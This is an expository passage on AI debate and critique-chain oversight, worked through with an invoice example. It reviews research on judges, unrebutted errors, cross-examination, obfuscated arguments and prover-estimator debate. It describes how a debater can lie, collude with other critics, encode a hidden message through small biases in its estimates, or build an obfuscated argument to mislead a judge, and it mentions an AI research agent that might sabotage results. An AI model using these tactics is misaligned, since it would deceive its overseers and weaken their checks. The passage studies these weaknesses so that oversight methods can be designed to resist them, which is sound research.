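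Opposed rewards can make a critic less lenient, but they can't make it notice an error it is unable to detect. A different model might notice the error if its training gave it different weaknesses. Even so, shared weaknesses don't always prevent good results. In their hardest tests, Shao and colleagues used a single model to write and check proofs, with 64 separate checks of each proof. Human experts confirmed that the model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those tests don't show how well the method would do on work that no expert can grade.

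### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They illustrated it with a game in which two agents see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The agents can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If the honest agent points to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest agent can reply that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the area, and the liar then needs another lie to explain why there is no green there. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest agent reveals. When the researchers played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie, but they did no formal experiment.

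The claim holds only if the opponent finds the lie, has an incentive to expose it and has enough turns to do so. The judge must also recognise the refutation and penalise the liar.

Finding the lie is easy in the photograph game because both agents see the whole picture. In general, finding a lie may take far more work than the opponent can do. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep that work manageable, but only for tasks that people could have checked in full.

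Whether an opponent points out mistakes depends on the rewards. Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that agents may protect each other if the game is not zero-sum. For example, developers might reward both agents when both answers look good, or penalise both when a debate is inconclusive. Each agent then gains by ignoring the other's mistakes. Critics in a chain could also protect each other under the local rule. If every critic approved the one before, all but the last would earn their points without any check by the judge.

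The judge is also a weak point. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after reading a debate. A refutation doesn't reduce a liar's reward if the judge doesn't understand or believe it.

Even a judge who recognises a lie may not punish it enough. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater caught lying to lose automatically. Michael and colleagues point out that, under this rule, the best debaters would never lie if lies are easier to refute than the truth. They dropped the rule in their own experiments, so a debater caught lying might lose only that argument.

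An automatic loss doesn't deter a debater who is already losing. If the proposer of the $1,010 bill has only a 5% chance of winning honestly, any lie with a better chance than that is worth telling. The rule works mainly by discouraging the proposer from choosing $1,010 in the first place. It can't do that in experiments where researchers assign one debater the wrong answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that lying puts a model at a disadvantage. But a model's beliefs can be wrong, and a model that believed the tax was $50 would have the same advantage when defending that figure.

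### Losing with the truth

A debater with the right answer can lose even if nobody lies. Kovařík and Carey studied a simplified debate in which two agents each give an answer and then take turns revealing true facts, with the same limited number of turns each. They left lies out because an opponent could expose a lie and the judge could test and penalise it, so debaters would gain nothing by lying. They therefore assumed a favourable version of debate's central claim.

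After the last turn, the judge has a belief b, and the agent that answered a₁ against an opponent's a₂ receives

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

Each agent therefore gains when the judge ends up closer to its answer than to the opponent's. The judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why an agent chose to reveal it.

If the question depends on at most N facts, the true answer wins, because an honest agent can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. If it depends on N+1 facts, the judge can end up completely wrong.

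For example, suppose the question is whether all 16 of a customer's bills are correct, and they are. The honest agent uses its eight turns to reveal eight correct bills, while the opponent uses its eight turns to talk about delivery dates. If the judge gave each bill a 50% chance of being correct at the start, it now puts the chance that all 16 are correct at 1 in 256, and the opponent wins without saying anything false. If the judge instead gave each bill a 99% chance, it ends at 92% and reaches the right verdict, so the outcome depends heavily on the judge's starting beliefs.

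The halving debate avoids this problem because the opponent has to say which half of the disputed total is wrong. Kovařík and Carey, whose agents could only reveal facts, think debates will need broader claims that commit the speaker to a position. An honest agent could then claim that every bill is correct and challenge the opponent to name one that isn't.

An opponent can also waste the honest agent's turns. For example, it might reveal that the customer's account was on hold that week, which would cancel the discount. The honest agent then has to spend a turn showing that the hold ended before the order. Both facts are true, but the first would mislead the judge without the second. Kovařík and Carey constructed questions where it takes several turns to explain why one such fact is misleading. In those cases, misleading the judge is easier than correcting the false impression, whereas debate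 relies on correction being easier.

Debates work better when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. The order of the facts then makes no difference, and both agents do best by using their strongest ones. But the number of turns can still decide the result. Suppose a supplier and a customer disagree about whether some goods arrived, and the judge starts at even odds. The supplier has three pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds of delivery by 4, 2 and 2. The customer has three that each divide the odds by 3. After one turn each, the odds are 4 to 3 that the goods arrived. After three turns each, they are 16 to 27, so the judge should favour the customer. A short exchange favours the side with the best single argument, and short critique chains carry the same risk.

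Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the debaters' rewards change a lot when they speak in the opposite order, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In their model, the judge's possible error is at least half the difference between the beliefs the two orders produce.

### Winning honestly and still misleading

Even if honest debaters always won, that wouldn't by itself show that a winning debater is honest. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat the winner's honesty as a claim that needs its own support. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument that the agent is safe requires both that it has become good at debate and that being good at debate makes it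 mostly honest.

A debater might also answer the question truthfully but use the debate for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence chosen to suggest that cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe something that nobody debated. None of the three reward rules would prevent this. A critic could report the tax error correctly but word the report to suggest that the supplier overcharges on purpose.

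Holland and colleagues analysed this mathematically using the debate protocol where a debater estimates a probability at each step and the opponent can challenge any estimate. The debater moves every estimate slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact it wants to convey. If each change is small enough, the opponent can't distinguish it from ordinary sampling error, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. But the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of each change's size, until the hidden fact is almost fully revealed.

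In this protocol, the changes that are provably safe for the debater are smaller than about 0.04 percentage points, even when the conclusion is not very sensitive to errors. Changes that small could take millions of steps to reveal much of the hidden fact, so the danger in this model is greatest in very long computations. The bridge example suggests that ordinary language gives a debater more freedom, but the mathematics doesn't measure how much.

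The proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average but a consistent bias remains, so a check over 10,000 steps can detect a bias about 100 times smaller than a check of one step can. Honest debaters would still win at least 60% of the time when they are right, and debaters with a detectable bias would win less than 1% of the time. This requires the judge to check more estimates.

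### Measuring the reward for honesty

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge is right, which can hide a bad incentive. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI model says. This judge would often be right, because current models mostly choose correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time on school mathematics in their tests. But the model would earn the same reward for a lie, so the judge would give it no reason to be truthful.

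They therefore run each method twice, once with the agent defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, and measure how much more the agent earns for defending the true one. With the scoring rule they used for their results, the difference is 2(p − q), where p is the judge's belief in the true answer when the agent defends it, and q is the judge's belief in the false answer when the agent defends that. The maximum is 2, and the judge who believes whatever the agent argues scores 0.

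| Method | Average difference in reward | Gap in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to tell the truth, but its lead over the judge working alone was small. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, which suggests that asking questions made the judge easier to mislead. More persuasive agents had a greater incentive to be truthful in debates, but not in consultancies.

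The researchers used only 100 questions and one weak judge, GPT-4o mini. They also told the models which answer to defend, so the results show what a judge would reward but leave open what a model would learn to do in training.

The benchmark did not include a critique chain, though its measure could also apply to critics. With the made-up chances for the invoice, the local rule gives a critic a 95% chance of a point for reporting the misspelling, 80% for reporting the tax error, and 10% for making the false claim about the discount. A test that compared only true statements with false ones would seem to show a strong incentive to be honest, but it would miss the incentive to report the misspelling instead of the tax error.

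## False statements that nobody answers

An unrebutted error is a false statement in the transcript that no later statement answers. Suppose a critic tells the judge that shipping now costs $65, and nobody mentions shipping again. The supplier's terms set shipping at $60, so a judge who takes the silence for agreement would reject a correct bill of $1,005. How much the judge should infer from the silence depends largely on whether anyone had a reason to answer the critic.

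### What silence is evidence of

Silence can be strong evidence that a claim is true in a debate, but almost no evidence in a chain of critiques without rewards. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the judge starts out thinking the shipping claim is as likely to be true as false. In a debate, the proposer may lose if the claim stands, so it might dispute the claim 90% of the time if it is false and 20% of the time if it is true. If the proposer says nothing, the chance that the claim is false drops from 50% to 11%. In a chain without rewards, the next critic might dispute the claim only 30% of the time if it is false and 20% of the time if it is true, so silence lowers the chance only to 47%.

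Even in a debate, a false statement goes unanswered unless the opponent notices the error and can explain it. The opponent also needs a later turn with enough room to do so, and rules that let it return to the claim. It must also have no better use for that turn, since an opponent with one short statement left will sensibly use it for its best point.

The photograph game of Irving and colleagues nearly meets these conditions. An agent that hears a lie about a pixel can win at once by revealing that pixel, so the researchers treat a choice not to reveal it as an admission that the other agent told the truth. Written arguments can rarely be refuted so easily and decisively. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human debaters had the whole story in front of them and wanted to win, yet the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts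 after their debates.

An opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between people about tricky physics questions, describes one about water squirting from two pipes. One researcher played both sides. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong, because that result would allow a perpetual motion machine if there were no friction, but couldn't find the faulty step. A judge who accepts any argument in which the opponent can't find the fault would have accepted this one.

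The same researchers tried requiring each debater to concede or challenge every objection to its argument, rather than letting it stay silent. If the debaters conceded every objection, the debate ended, and the researchers told the judge to assume that each conceded objection would probably have held up and that there were no obvious objections to anything else. They were "pretty sure" that this instruction was wrong. For example, an honest debater with a 90% chance of winning might face a false objection. If the debater challenges it, that one point decides the whole debate, and the debater might have an 80% chance of winning it. If conceding leaves an 85% chance of winning overall, the debater is more likely to win by conceding, even though the objection is false. The judge can't tell how much weight to give a concession without knowing how debaters decide when to concede, and debaters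 decide partly by guessing how the judge will interpret the concession.

In an example about a very long proof, Irving and colleagues suggest a neater way to get a commitment. The agent attacking the proof has to name the *first* mistake, which commits it to accepting everything before that point. An opponent who names the tax as the first wrong line of the invoice accepts the price and the discount, and can't dispute them after losing the argument about tax. A critique chain could use this rule too, though it wouldn't commit the opponent to anything about the lines after the tax.

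The judge also has to notice which objections went unanswered. In the early, free-form debates run by Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions or asked new ones, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. The debates didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A running list of open objections would take little effort to keep and would help the judge in either protocol.

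### How a verdict passes down a chain

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), Dung set out to formalise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". His theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen give an equivalent version with two rules. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", and "out" if at least one attacker is "in".

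In Dung's terms, a set of arguments S defends an argument if S attacks everything that attacks it. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes gives the grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments to accept. Suppose the only attacks are a critique C₁ of an answer A and a critique C₂ of C₁. Nothing attacks C₂, so F(∅) = {C₂}. C₂ defeats A's only attacker and so reinstates A, which makes the next set {A, C₂}. Applying F again changes nothing, so this is the grounded extension.

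The table applies this to the dispute over tax, with the chain ending after two, three or four critiques.

| Statement | Two critiques | Three critiques | Four critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: the bill is $1,010 (false) | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| 1: The tax should be $45 | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| 2: The supplier taxes the full $1,000 (false) | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| 3: The terms tax the discounted price | | Stands | Falls |
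| 4: Those terms have expired (false) | | | Stands |

The third critique corrects the verdict, but a false fourth critique reverses every result. In a chain without branches, the answer stands whenever the number of critiques is even, regardless of their content. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the judge's check of the last statement. A judge who finds that the fourth critique is false can remove it and apply the rule again to the rest. Even then, reinstating an answer only restores the standing it had before it was attacked and does not correct any other errors in it.

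Branches make unrebutted errors more dangerous. Suppose a critic attacks the correct bill of $1,005 by falsely claiming that the discount starts at 50 units and that shipping costs $65. The next critic refutes only the claim about the discount. In Dung's theory, one surviving attacker is enough to defeat an argument, so a judge who follows the theory rejects the correct bill because of the unanswered shipping claim. This judge treats every unanswered objection as sound, which is too generous to the objector when nobody in the chain had a reason to reply. To avoid the error, the judge would have to check the shipping charge, or the designer would have to require critics to answer every objection.

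Someone also has to decide which statements attack which. If one critic asserts without evidence that tax applies to the full price, and the next asserts the opposite, also without evidence, each attacks the other. The grounded extension of that chain is empty, so a cautious judge should neither accept nor reject the bill. A quotation from the supplier's terms would settle the disagreement.

According to *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, the logician John Horty rejects reinstatement when all three arguments are in dispute over the same final conclusion. Suppose a tax calculation gives a total of $1,010, a critic says the customer owes $1,005, and another critic replies that a $5 handling charge brings the total to $1,010. If the charge is real, the total is right, but that is no reason to believe the original tax calculation again.

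### Refuted objections leave a mark

People only partly follow Dung's rule. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, asked 20 people in Dubai to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One argument was that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The attack was that the battery is working because someone changed it that day, and the reply was that nobody changed it because the garage was closed. Across six such sets, the average rating of the conclusion was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the reply, so the reply reversed only about two-thirds of the drop.

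Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment, and 103 people completed it. The average was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the reply. A separate group that saw all three statements at once averaged 5.12, so revealing the statements one at a time doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the original argument always came first, so the order may have contributed. The researchers warn that participants may have read the statements as attacking each other, since the two sides contradict each other about the battery. In that case, some lasting doubt would be reasonable.

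A false objection can therefore help a dishonest critic even when the next critic refutes it. The same effect may also make the proposer less candid. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that software meant to persuade people may do better to avoid discussions that could reveal an objection, even one it can answer. A proposer trained on the judge's confidence could learn to do the same.

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) includes the incomplete recovery in a mathematical model, in which statements further along the chain also have less effect on the original claim. If a judge behaved as the model describes, the false fourth critique about the tax would have less effect than Dung's rule implies, but so would the true third critique.

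### The untested last statement

Nobody answers the final statement in a critique chain or in a debate with a fixed number of turns. If the judge can't check that statement without help, the last speaker can lie without being exposed. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, moving last helped the honest side. Moving last can't hurt a player in that game, because the second player can ignore the first player's pixels and use any winning strategy the first player had.

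Sometimes a judge decides before the debaters can correct the judge's own reasoning. In a third of the wrong verdicts after debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. Requiring one more turn after any change of mind would deal with some of these cases.

A designer can choose which side speaks last. Suppose a judge believes a false final statement 30% of the time. The judge may then approve up to 30% of wrong bills if the bill's defender always speaks last, or reject up to 30% of correct ones if the attacker does. Approving wrong answers usually does more harm in training, which is a reason to let the attacker speak last. In an alternating chain, that means using an odd number of critiques.

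Simultaneous turns treat the two sides equally, but they leave two untested statements at the end instead of one. Irving and colleagues also expected simultaneous turns to make the game noisier or harder to learn. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a format with no replies at all. Two copies of a model each wrote one argument about a hidden story without seeing the other's, and tried to anticipate obvious objections. After training, a judge model picked the right answer out of two 77.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a judge trained without the arguments. So opposed arguments can help even without replies. But in this format, the lack of a reply to a claim isn't evidence about whether the claim is true, because the other side never read it.

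Irving and colleagues considered two further corrections. The judge could read two debates, the second with the speaking order reversed, which doubles the reading. If judges can give graded scores instead of just naming a winner, the disadvantaged side could instead receive bonus points, as the second player does in Go. Both corrections make the contest fairer, but neither tests the last statement.

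Competitive debates often ban new arguments in the closing speech. In a debate about an invoice, this rule would stop the last speaker from inventing a handling charge when nobody can reply. The speaker could still answer an earlier point falsely, and an opponent who noticed a tax error too late would not be allowed to raise it. No known experiment isolates the rule's effect on AI debates or critique chains.

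Ending the debate when one side resigns, as in the original proposal, does the most to change how the judge can treat the last statement. The other side could have answered and chose not to, so the judge has some reason to read its silence as a concession. But a losing agent in a zero-sum game gains nothing by resigning and might as well try another lie. A small penalty for each turn would give it a reason to stop. Michael and colleagues decided against penalizing debaters for length, because a debater who expected to lose might then make a worse argument just to lose faster. In a chain of critiques, the equivalent of resignation is a critic that reports no objections, and the judge has to decide whether to believe it.

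### Cross-examination

Cross-examination deals with a particular kind of last-minute lie, in which a speaker changes what an earlier statement meant. Suppose the proposer defends the wrong bill with two claims:

1. The supplier charges tax on the price.
2. Five per cent of the price is $50.

Claim 1 is true if "the price" means the discounted $900, and claim 2 is true if it means the full $1,000. The bill is correct only if both claims are true in the same sense. When the opponent attacks either claim, the proposer can say it meant the price that makes that claim true. Barnes and colleagues repeatedly ran into this tactic. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest side used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes only the ice and sometimes the ice and the air. The honest side struggled to expose the switch within its 250-character limit.

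Their remedy lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, just after the opponent wrote the disputed text. The copy doesn't know which claim will be attacked. If the debater asks whether "the price" means before or after the discount, the copy can say "after", which makes claim 2 false, or "before", which makes claim 1 false. If different copies give different answers, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. The debater can ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to quote, so the judge reads very little extra.

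In theory, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. The added power comes from the copies, which in effect keep a lying debater to one account, even when that account is far too long for the judge to read. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several examples but reported no measured gain in accuracy. They worried that a debater might give evasive answers. They also thought the game might have no stable solution, because each debater does better if it is unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but consistent with its own earlier copies.

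People can't be copied like this. The researchers' substitute was to use teams of two and keep one partner out of the room, but it was untested. Copying a language model takes only the transcript up to the right point, so a critique chain could let each critic question a copy of the model that wrote an earlier level. This would stop the last critic from redefining an old claim unnoticed, but it wouldn't catch a new falsehood such as the one about the expired terms.

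### When refuting one point is enough

Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to lose if its opponent refutes any one of its points. This rule keeps debates short. If every statement depends on four others and the dispute goes three levels deep, answering everything would take 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 replies, while following one disputed statement at each level takes three.

When an opponent needs to refute only one point to win, its silence on the others is weaker evidence that they are true. It has no reason to answer them, so a good debate can contain several false statements that nobody disputes. The judge learns only which point the opponent thought it could refute. If that point holds up, the judge has some reason to trust the others, provided the opponent was good at choosing which point to attack.

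If a judge counts unanswered claims, a debater who makes 20 false claims against an opponent with room for three replies would do well, because 17 would go unanswered. Under the one-refutation rule, each extra false claim only gives the opponent another claim to refute. The rule stops protecting against this tactic if the judge still credits the other 19 claims after one is refuted, as people may be inclined to do.

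Honest but careless speakers do badly, since an opponent who is right about the tax can still lose for making a false claim about the discount. A chain designer could set the critic's reward separately from the verdict on the bill, so that the false objection lowers the reward but the judge still rejects the bill because of the tax. The proposer would then need protection from large numbers of false objections, since any one left unanswered could get a correct bill rejected. A limit on the objections' total length would help, such as the 250 characters per round that Barnes and colleagues allowed each debater.

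The rule suits an invoice, where one wrong line makes the total wrong, but it works poorly when a case rests on several weak points together. Suppose the customer's discount depends on whether 40 units came from one order or two. If the odds start even and five independent signs each double the odds that it was one order, they bring the odds to 32 to 1. Refuting one sign still leaves 16 to 1, yet the debater defending it would lose. If debaters have to state their confidence in each sign, as Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent has to show that the confidence was too high. But if all five signs come from the same clerk's notes, they aren't independent, and 32 to 1 may be far too high even if the confidence stated in each sign is right. A debater could state the total as a separate claim, which the opponent could then challenge. Irving and colleagues thought such summaries would work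 when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

In the debate agenda described in the Anthropic update, the judge weighs the entire argument and no longer looks for a single decisive point. The judge can also leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a convincing case. Its designers expected this approach to be less brittle, but they also expected some questions to take extreme effort to settle and others perhaps to be impossible. In the question about the two pipes, a judge weighing everything might have sided with the simple argument that perpetual motion is impossible, whereas a judge ruling only on the Bernoulli argument would have heard no specific fault in it. Barnes and colleagues still preferred the narrow ruling, because they doubted that people could weigh two large arguments in a subject they don't understand.

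## Claims that an answer has no flaw

A critic that finds nothing wrong with an answer can say so or stay silent. Either way, the judge learns less than from a critic that finds an error, because one error proves that an answer is flawed, whereas a claim that it has no flaw covers every step. A critic can show that the bill for $1,010 is wrong by pointing out that 5% of $900 is $45, but to show that a bill for $1,005 is right, it has to check the price, the discount, the tax, the shipping and the addition.

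Judges can overlook this difference when a critique fails. In the invoice chain, the second critic reinstates the answer by refuting one false objection about the discount. That gives the judge no information about the tax error, which neither critic mentioned. The judge should accept the bill only if they have another reason to think a critic would have noticed and reported such an error.

### What a critic's silence is worth

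A critic's silence is stronger evidence that an answer has no flaw if the critic usually finds most flaws. Suppose that 30 of every 100 bills are wrong and that the critic never objects to a correct one. The table compares a critic that finds 90% of the wrong bills with one that finds 40%.

| | Finds 90% | Finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bills it objects to | 27 | 12 |
| Wrong bills it passes | 3 | 18 |
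| Correct bills it passes | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that a bill it passes is wrong | 3 in 73, or 4% | 18 in 88, or 20% |

When the better critic points out no flaw, the chance that the answer has one falls from 30% to 4%. It falls only to 20% when the weaker critic points out none, so the judge learns little. These chances also depend on how often answers are wrong to begin with. On questions so hard that 80% of answers are wrong, the chance of a flaw is still 29% after the better critic points out none.

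A refuted objection can tell the judge as much as the critic's silence would, or nothing, depending on why the critic raised it. If the better critic reads the whole bill and makes its false claim about the discount only because it found no real error, the chance of a flaw is again 4%. But if it makes that claim before reading further, the judge learns nothing about the other lines, and the chance stays at about 30%. The judge couldn't tell these cases apart from the transcript, which would be the same in both.

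Developers can estimate how many flaws a critic finds by planting errors in correct answers and counting how many it reports. The estimate may be too high, because planted errors could be easier to notice than those a similar model makes on its own.

Several critics' failure to find a flaw is stronger evidence that an answer has none if the critics don't tend to miss the same flaws. If five independent critics each find 40% of flaws and none of them finds one in the answer, the chance that it has a flaw would fall from 30% to 3%.

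The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, includes repeated checks of this kind. Developers would train a version of the model to check each research paper that the AI agent writes, using questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They would then hold several debates about the paper and use it only if it passed every one. This rule would also reject some sound papers. If each debate wrongly failed a sound paper 2% of the time, five independent debates would reject about 10% of them.

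### Writing "no flaw" down

If each critic may attack only the statement before it, a critic who says nothing ends the chain, because the next critic has nothing to attack. The judge then has only that silence as evidence. A designer can avoid this by requiring the critic to write "this bill has no flaw" as a claim. The next critic can then refute the claim with one example, such as the tax, and the judge can check that example against the supplier's terms. The automated scoring in DeepSeekMath-V2 has no such step, because its meta-verifier checks only the problems that an analysis reports.

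A detailed claim is easier to refute than a general one. If a critic has to write "the tax is 5% of $900, which is $50", anyone can check the arithmetic and see that the tax should be $45. The logic-gate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies this idea to every step of a calculation, since each output Alice writes down is in effect a claim that she computed that gate correctly. Bob gains nothing by naming a gate that she computed correctly, so he has no reason to invent an error.

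Bob's acceptance is conclusive in that protocol because the researchers assume he has unlimited computing power and will find any error. If the opponent found 40% of errors, its acceptance would leave the same 20% chance of a flaw as before. Other debate protocols also depend on how well the opponent finds errors. In the version that Holland and colleagues analysed, the verdict follows the proposer's final output if the opponent never challenges an estimate. This rule treats silence as acceptance, so a poor search by the opponent leads directly to a bad verdict.

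A critic also needs a reason not to write "no flaw" on everything. Suppose it gains one point if the claim survives and loses c points if the next critic refutes it. If 30% of bills are wrong and the next critic finds every flaw, a critic that never reads the bills earns 0.7 − 0.3c on average, so c has to exceed 2.3 for this strategy to lose points. If the next critic finds only 40% of flaws, it refutes only 12% of the claims, and c has to exceed 7.3. A critic that finds 90% of flaws itself could still gain points by making the claim when it finds none, because the same next critic would refute fewer than 2% of its no-flaw claims.

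*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI model may reach a conclusion in a few steps that only another AI model can judge, while a version of the argument that people can judge would be far too long to write out. The debaters then have to break the argument into parts and explore only some of them. This works in the halving debate because the opponent can tell which subtotal is wrong. It can fail when the opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which part is wrong.

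### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be correct for the conclusion to hold. One step is wrong, but neither the proposer nor its opponent knows which, so each step looks 99% likely to be correct. An honest opponent who knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false can only say that there is an error somewhere.

This is an obfuscated argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people defending wrong answers could often construct such arguments in debates about physics. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. The misleading argument about two water pipes is an example.

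A debater can build a flawed argument for an answer without knowing where the flaw is. In the general method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater starts from the answer and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then asserts the claim and argues that it supports the answer. Repeating this produces either a claim that happens to be true or a collection of plausible false claims from which almost anything follows.

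They also give a version in formal logic. A debater wants to prove a false statement F, and picks an unrelated statement A that is 50% likely to be true. F follows from two claims, "A is true" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the debater's claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements B and C that are also 50% likely to be true.

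| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true has to give each claim a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims without adding another error. After seven rounds, including the one that introduced A, there are 128 claims, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

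A correct argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors because it fails a reliable test for being prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. To always tell which of these claims is false, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number, which is extremely hard. But the dishonest debater can also say that the proof of the test must contain a mistake, without saying where.

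The researchers didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that it is sound, just as it is when the critic that finds 90% of flaws reports none. In the physics debates, however, an expert's confidence might come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument the judge can follow.

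### Why both methods fail in their simple form

In a simple debate about the 100 steps, the opponent has to name the faulty one. A guess has a 1% chance of being right. The other 99% of the time, the judge checks a correct step and rules for the wrong answer.

A critique chain reaches the same result in a different way. The critic objects to one step, the next critic shows that the step is correct, and the judge sees that the objection failed. Stating explicitly that the answer has no flaw doesn't help, because the next critic can't find an example that refutes the claim. The judge also can't simply accept the complaint that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about 100 correct steps.

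Checking a sample of the steps helps the judge little. Suppose the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to have no errors or exactly one. After finding that ten randomly chosen steps are correct, the judge should still put the chance of an error at 47%.

Checking all 100 steps would show whether the argument is correct, but only if the judge is very reliable. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of rejecting at least one step of a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in their own examples, where honest arguments that they had less than half written out already had about 30 parts. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

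They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. Repeating a debate five times would add little protection if the opponent had only a 1% chance of finding the flaw each time. The argument must therefore be either short or so robust that only many errors could overturn it. If it is short enough, both sides can write it out in full and a model trained to imitate the judge can check every step, which makes an elaborate debate unnecessary. A solution to obfuscated arguments is one of the key assumptions in UK AISI's plan.

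### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relieves the opponent of having to find the flaw. The opponent, Bob, states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer, Alice, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The steps are as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that her answer is right. The higher it is, the larger her expected starting reward.
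2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely various combinations are. Together they imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from his first estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains on average in proportion to the difference, and he loses the same amount. If it moves the other way, she loses.
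4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When the subclaims are simple enough, the human judge decides whether the chosen one is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she predicted the direction.

If Alice's conclusion rests on the 100 steps with one unknown error, Bob can defeat her argument without finding the error. He says that her answer has a 0% chance of being right, that each step has a 99% chance, and that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she then picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points if the step is true, which happens 99% of the time, and loses 0.99 if it is false, so her average gain is zero.

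The protocol has trouble when all 100 steps are correct. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, and he will be wrong by only one percentage point whichever step Alice picks. He can therefore deny a true conclusion with only a small penalty. The researchers accept that honest arguments like this one can fail, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish them from false arguments of the same kind.

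To do well, Alice needs an argument in which Bob can't split a large lie into small errors across many subclaims. In the example of the 99 papers, suppose that 66 actually support the assumption. To deny completely that a majority support it, Bob has to say that at least 17 of those 66 don't, in every case he considers possible. His estimate for at least one of them must be about 26 percentage points too low, and Alice can choose that paper.

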